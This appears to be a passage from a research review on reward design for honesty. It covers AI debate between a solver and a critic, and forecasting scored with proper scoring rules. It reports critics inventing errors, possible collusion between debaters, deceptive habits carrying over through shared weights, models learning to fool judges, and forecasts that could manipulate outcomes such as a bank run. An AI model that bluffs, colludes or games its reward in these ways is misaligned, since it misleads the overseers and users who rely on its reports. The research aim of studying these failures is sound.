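Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a way to predict the effects of training with less compute. In a 2026 study, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They then calculated which solutions would win if each side used the best of several attempts. This method, called best-of-N, applies some of the pressure of training without changing the model.

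On programming problems, picking the judge's top-rated solutions lowered accuracy, but adding a critic reversed this effect. Choosing the strongest critiques made almost no further difference. A reply from the solver helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary experiments, debate with a critic that did not train alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. Both findings could hold if a fixed critic is good enough at first but a solver in training gradually learns tricks that the critic misses. Best-of-N can find only tricks that already appear among the 50 solutions, and Arcadia Alignment notes that it cannot show a trick spreading because it works on every question. Arcadia Alignment's study also covered only 28 questions, with debaters that had no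 private reasoning, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

This disagreement matters for honesty as well as accuracy. If a fixed critic were enough, developers could benefit from criticism without rewarding any model for bluffing.

### An advocate that may lie

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about a dishonest critic, because they would deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. In their view, the protocol still works when the critic lies, as long as the solver's first answer is correct and well-behaved.

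Rule 3.3 would forbid a real defence attorney from using invented quotations like the critic's. A critic that can win with an invented flaw has less reason to find a real one, just as an advocate in Dewatripont and Tirole's model has less reason to look for real evidence when they can forge it.

A lie about a solution can also distort the solver's reward. Lies that persuade the judge only when the solution is wrong still lead to the right verdict, though by accident. But if they work equally well against correct solutions, the solver has less reason to be correct. The argument therefore holds only while the judge rejects most false attacks on correct solutions.

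In one experiment with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. The judge did worse than with the usual instructions, and the critic kept inventing errors throughout training. But the solver soon ignored its instructions, and its peak accuracy roughly matched that of ordinary debate, apparently because solving the problem was still the easiest way to win. The researchers call this a mild test, since following a bad instruction is different from having learned to deceive.

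Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose starting with models that do not collude and training them in a way that discourages collusion.

### Whether the critic's habits reach the solver

Discarding the critic's messages does not undo its training. The critic and the solver share one set of weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and each batch adjusted them for both roles. The deployed solver differs from the critic mainly in its prompt.

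The evidence from mathematics is fairly reassuring. Late in debate training, the solver did not use fake comments as the lone solver had, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. But a critic had been attacking answers of this kind throughout training. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether the model had become more willing to bluff elsewhere, and they leave deception to future work. Wells and colleagues also measured the solver's accuracy rather than its honesty.

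*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) used a similar arrangement earlier, randomly assigning one model a "helpful" or "sneaky" role. In the sneaky role, the model was rewarded most for making a wrong solution convincing. The same model was therefore trained on rewards for both deception and honest work.

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest measurement of whether such habits spread. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on party games such as Werewolves, in which some players hide their identity and the rest try to find them. The reward depended on which side won. They then tested the model on AI-LieDar, a separate set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to conceal unwelcome information.

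After reinforcement learning, the model told outright falsehoods in 31% of conversations, down from 47% just before it. Partial lies, such as concealment and evasive answers, rose from 27% to 45%, and the share of truthful answers did not change significantly. In the games, hidden players had similarly come to make fewer statements they knew to be false and more accusations against players they knew to be innocent, which the game record could not disprove. The style of deception seems to have carried over to ordinary conversation, while the amount stayed about the same. A small model playing Werewolves is only a rough guide to how a debating critic would behave, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that habits learned in one role won't appear outside it.

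Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that a model learns less bad behaviour from flawed training examples if the training prompt explicitly asks for that behaviour. By that logic, DeepMind's standard prompt was a poor choice because it asked for honesty while the reward encouraged dishonesty. A prompt that openly allowed the critic to lie might better contain the habit of lying, but Wichers and colleagues trained models to imitate examples, and the effect may differ in debate training.

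Containment is also incomplete. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes a model trained on insecure code under a prompt that called the model malicious and evil. The model rarely misbehaved without that prompt, but telling it that it was evil brought the misbehaviour back, and a prompt that only told it to write secure code also did so to some degree.

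This complicates the plan to deploy only the solver. People often ask general-purpose models to review an essay, a program or a colleague's argument, which is much closer to the critic's task than to the solver's. A model that has learned never to concede that a solution is right could be a poor reviewer even if its own answers are excellent. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suggest that developers might sometimes run the full debate after deployment to catch bad behaviour, which would involve the critic too.

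Separate weights for the two roles would remove the direct route between them, but Kenton and colleagues say this would double the memory needed. Keeping the critic's training in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can remove before deployment, might use less memory. Results from other pairs of roles are mixed on how separation affects performance. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a shared adapter did slightly better at first, but separate ones did better by the end as the roles began to interfere with each other. In *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026), sharing was consistently better. Both papers compare task performance, not honesty.

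Researchers could settle much of this by training two solvers, one that shares weights with its critic and one whose critic is a separate model. They could then give both solvers jobs with no judge or opponent, such as reviewing correct work or reporting on a task they had failed. If the solver with shared weights invented more flaws or hid more failures, the likely cause would be training the critic on the same weights.

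### Beyond mathematics

Competition problems have definite answers, and the normal judge could solve about two-thirds of them without help. A judge of essays or research proposals has no definite answer against which to check a confident critic. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones when there is no objective answer.

Even in mathematics, the experiments measured only the final answer. A solver can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so a judge who finds a mistake in the working still has to decide whether the answer is wrong, possibly by solving the problem again. This makes the judge's job harder than the theory of debate suggests. The results also don't show whether the solver's reasoning became any sounder. The judge and the solver were closely related models of fairly similar ability, and a much wider gap in ability might cause different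 failures.

The researchers needed the answer key to find this remedy. It let them see that accuracy collapsed when critiques had no length limit and held steady when they were limited to 150 words. A developer training a model to write essays would have to choose a limit without an answer key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the answer key. But the most successful model in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment learned to fool a judge of that kind too.

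## Forecasting: scores that pay for accuracy

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. A model trained to persuade jurors can raise its reward by inventing a confession, but a forecaster's argument can't change whether it rains tomorrow. The developer still has to choose a scoring rule that makes honest forecasting the best strategy.

### Why the honest probability costs least

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain. Rewarding correct yes-or-no calls gives the forecaster no reason to distinguish 70% from 99%, since the best call is "rain" in both cases. Penalizing the gap between the forecast and the result, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, is worse because it rewards exaggeration. The average penalty would be 0.42 for a forecast of 70% but only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

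The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, squares the gap:

Brier score = (forecast − result)²

Lower is better. Squaring makes a large error much more expensive than a small one, which removes the gain from exaggerating.

| Forecast | Cost if it rains | Cost if it stays dry | Average cost when the chance of rain is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
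| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The same holds for any probability. If the forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p, the expected cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so only honest reporting is optimal. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) calls a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

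The second term gives forecasters a reason to do research. Suppose the questions in a set all seem to have a 50% chance of a yes, which gives an average penalty of 0.25. If a forecaster does some reading and can then separate them into questions with a 20% chance and questions with an 80% chance, the average penalty falls to 0.16.

### How a contest spoils the score

Most organisers give a prize to the forecaster with the best score instead of paying each forecaster according to their score. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance and another who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she considers 20% likely. She can raise her estimated chance of winning to 80% by reporting 95% instead, because she then wins if the event happens. Her expected Brier score worsens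 only from 0.16 to about 0.18.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe. In practice, the winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games modelled the other entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Prizes can also discourage cooperation. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site, give people a reason to withhold useful information.

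Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Their remedy is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With two forecasters, and with each one's score equal to 1 minus the Brier score, the rule is

chance of winning = (1 + own score − rival's score) / 2

In the example, the first forecaster now has a 50.5% chance of the prize if she reports 80%, and 49.4% if she reports 95%. Honesty now improves her chances, but the prize depends mostly on luck. If each event has its own lottery and the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries, the best forecaster becomes more likely to win as the number of events grows. But this version guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the events are unrelated.

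Developers run a similar contest when they compare many models and keep the best. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test of political questions that mostly depend on one close election. A model that treats one result as certain has about an even chance of an excellent score, while one that allows for both will look mediocre either way. Testing over several separate periods makes such a gamble less likely to succeed.

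Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions, much as surgeons improved their death rates by refusing sick patients. Somebody who knows only that a kind of event happens 5% of the time will get a better average score on such questions (0.0475) than an honest expert forecasting coin flips (0.25). Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, note that the usual scores don't account for which questions people chose to answer. In their data, good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones. Organisers can avoid the problem by giving everyone the same questions, or by measuring how much each forecaster improves on the crowd's estimate.

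### Training on events that have already happened

Waiting for events would make training slow, so researchers mostly use questions that were settled after the model's training data ends. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting platform where a contract's price serves as the crowd's probability. They later added 100,000 questions written by a program. A 14-billion-parameter model received each question with news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative of its Brier score.

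Training improved the Brier score on 1,265 new questions from 0.215 to 0.190 when the researchers combined seven forecasts from the trained model. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, scored 0.202. Calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.089 to 0.062; o1's was 0.093. The market did better on both measures, with a Brier score of 0.151 and a calibration error of 0.043.

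These results mean little if later information leaks into the test. Paleka and colleagues found that a search for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, prominently displayed the city's virology institute, because the search engine's ranking reflected what happened later. The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If a researcher in 2025 uses only questions that have been settled, and one asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) adds that instructing a model to ignore later events does not work reliably, because models cannot identify which of their information is too recent.

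Turtel and colleagues set every test forecast date after the last training result. They kept only test questions originally due to close by the time they built the set, and had another model look for headlines containing later news. They also showed the forecasting model each training question only once, because on a second pass it would already have learned the result.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) restricted the evidence more tightly in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They wrote roughly 52,000 questions from 248,000 news articles and let the model search only a fixed archive, cut off a month before each question resolved. More than 40% of the selected questions contained clues to the answer, so they had another model rewrite the revealing parts. Without this step, training made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it had learned to look for the clues.

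*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ruled out leaks by training models on events that had not yet happened. Each evening the system asked models about events due the next day, stored their forecasts, and filled in the rewards 24 hours later. Accuracy and calibration improved over successive rounds for all three models trained. The method is practical only for questions that resolve quickly, because a developer who wants good forecasts for 2040 cannot wait for the rewards. Skill at predicting tomorrow's temperature in Dallas may not carry over to such long-range questions.

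### A proper score can still teach exaggeration

The training method can distort a proper score. The group method that Gupta and Joshi describe subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model writes two forecasts, 80% and 100%. The bolder forecast scores 0.04 better if the event happens and 0.36 worse if it doesn't, so it scores worse on average. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better forecast +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap. The bolder forecast gets +1 four times out of five, so training reinforces it.

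Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that the standard method made models highly overconfident about chance events, while two other training methods left them well calibrated. In one of Turtel and colleagues' runs with the standard method, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers, where the division can also make a model too cautious or move probability to the wrong answer. In the experiments, the division made the model's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the answer it rated most likely was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

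Chandak and colleagues found that using correctness as the only reward harmed calibration. But in their open-ended questions, where the model gives an answer and its probability, a Brier-type reward alone discouraged the model from exploring hard questions. Under that reward, a guess with a stated probability of zero receives no penalty, whether or not the guess is good. They therefore combined the two rewards.

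### How good the trained forecasters are

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where 0 means answering 50% every time and 100 means perfect foresight, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. All the questions came from after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the training questions ran to December 2025 and the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, so training could have taught the model some of what happened after the test dates.

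Ye and colleagues trained a model to search for its own evidence in a dated news archive, using 1,028 events and asking about most of them on several dates. Accuracy on later events rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (Lower is better. With several possible answers, the score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, and can reach 2.) Most of the improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately. When both models were given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Giving the same model the articles found by the trained model instead of those found by the untrained one improved its score by less than 0.02.

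*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) claims that a small model beat the leading models at forecasting. The researchers trained it on 2,113 Polymarket questions and let it search the web, with three filters to block later information. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. A forecaster who answered 50% every time would have beaten both with 0.25. The questions were hard, since the researchers had excluded any that market prices showed as nearly settled, but the market still scored 0.189. Training did reduce the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. When the models could see the market price, their forecasts moved towards it, and none reliably beat it.

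*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (November 2026) reports a Brier score of 0.205 for GPT-5.5 on another set of Polymarket questions. That is 0.071 worse than the market, which implies a market score of about 0.134. But Mantic's system, using models without forecasting training, beat the community's forecast in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025.

### When the forecast changes the event

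The proof that honesty is best assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, quoting a 1956 paper that made the assumption explicit. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens without it. In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and worried readers withdraw their money. They give a formula for how the chance of a run depends on the forecast:

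chance of a run = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast of 10% produces a 10% chance of a run, so a forecaster who gives it is honest and has an expected Brier score of 0.09. A forecast of 100% produces a 94.6% chance. A forecaster who gives it is slightly dishonest and does ruinous harm to the bank, but has an expected score of 0.054, the best available. The score rewards the forecaster for making the outcome predictable, and the 100% forecast does better because a bank that is almost certain to fail is more predictable than one that will probably survive.

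Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scores can reward manipulation, and designed scores that avoid it in a theoretical model where the user can sometimes audit the forecaster. Training on past events is a simpler way to avoid manipulation, because a forecast can't change a result that is already fixed. The incentive could return if developers trained on live forecasts that people read and acted on.

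Someone who has bet on an outcome may try to change the measurement that settles the bet. Polymarket reportedly settled bets on the temperature in Paris using a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Euronews (2026), the sensor's reading jumped 4°C in twelve minutes on 6 April, while other sources showed different figures, and one user made almost €30,000. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the French weather agency filed a complaint about tampering. Outcomes can also be recorded wrongly by mistake. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when an automated system looked up the answers to generated questions.

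### Predicting a verdict or winning it

In law, a developer can reward a model for saying who won a case or for winning it. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and services to AI developers, tried the first. A small model received the background of a case, analysed it and gave a conclusion. An LLM judge compared the model's answer with the real ruling and checked it against a list of 7 to 20 criteria. Naming the correct winner was only one criterion, alongside others such as applying the right statute and covering the important facts.

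One case concerned a company that counted shops' stock with its own electronic equipment. The company argued that this was data processing and therefore exempt from sales tax in West Virginia. The court disagreed, because customers were paying for the counting. A model rewarded for winning on the company's behalf would have had a reason to exaggerate the equipment's importance. Rewarding the model for predicting the ruling gave it no such reason, though it could still try to impress the LLM judge on the criteria for good reasoning.

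Scale AI reports that training on 51 cases raised the model's accuracy from 71.79% to 79.49%, above GPT-4.1's 76.92%. These percentages correspond to 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39, although the report gives the size of the test set as 41. A gain of three cases is weak evidence that the training worked, and a lead of one case is too small to show that the trained model is better than GPT-4.1.

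A perfect predictor of verdicts would also predict the courts' mistakes. Suppose a court convicts 90% of guilty defendants and 30% of innocent ones, and the evidence suggests a 50% chance that a defendant is guilty. An honest forecaster would put the chance of conviction at 60%. If jurors believe confident witnesses too readily, a good forecast has to allow for that too. A defendant deciding on a plea offer needs this forecast, but it would be a poor guide for a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. If judges followed such forecasts, old errors would help produce new ones and make the forecasts look more accurate.

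Paying the people in the courtroom for accurate predictions would not be safe either. A defence lawyer who forecasts a 90% chance of conviction gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the client is convicted and 0.81 if the client is acquitted. Lower scores are better, so the lawyer would have a reason to lose the case.

A developer can also use a predictor to reward winning, by having a second model write arguments and reinforcing those that raise the predicted chance of success. Hackenburg and colleagues did something close to this when they used a model that predicted changes of opinion to choose each reply. Even if the predictor was scored on accuracy, the model writing the arguments would again be rewarded for persuasion.
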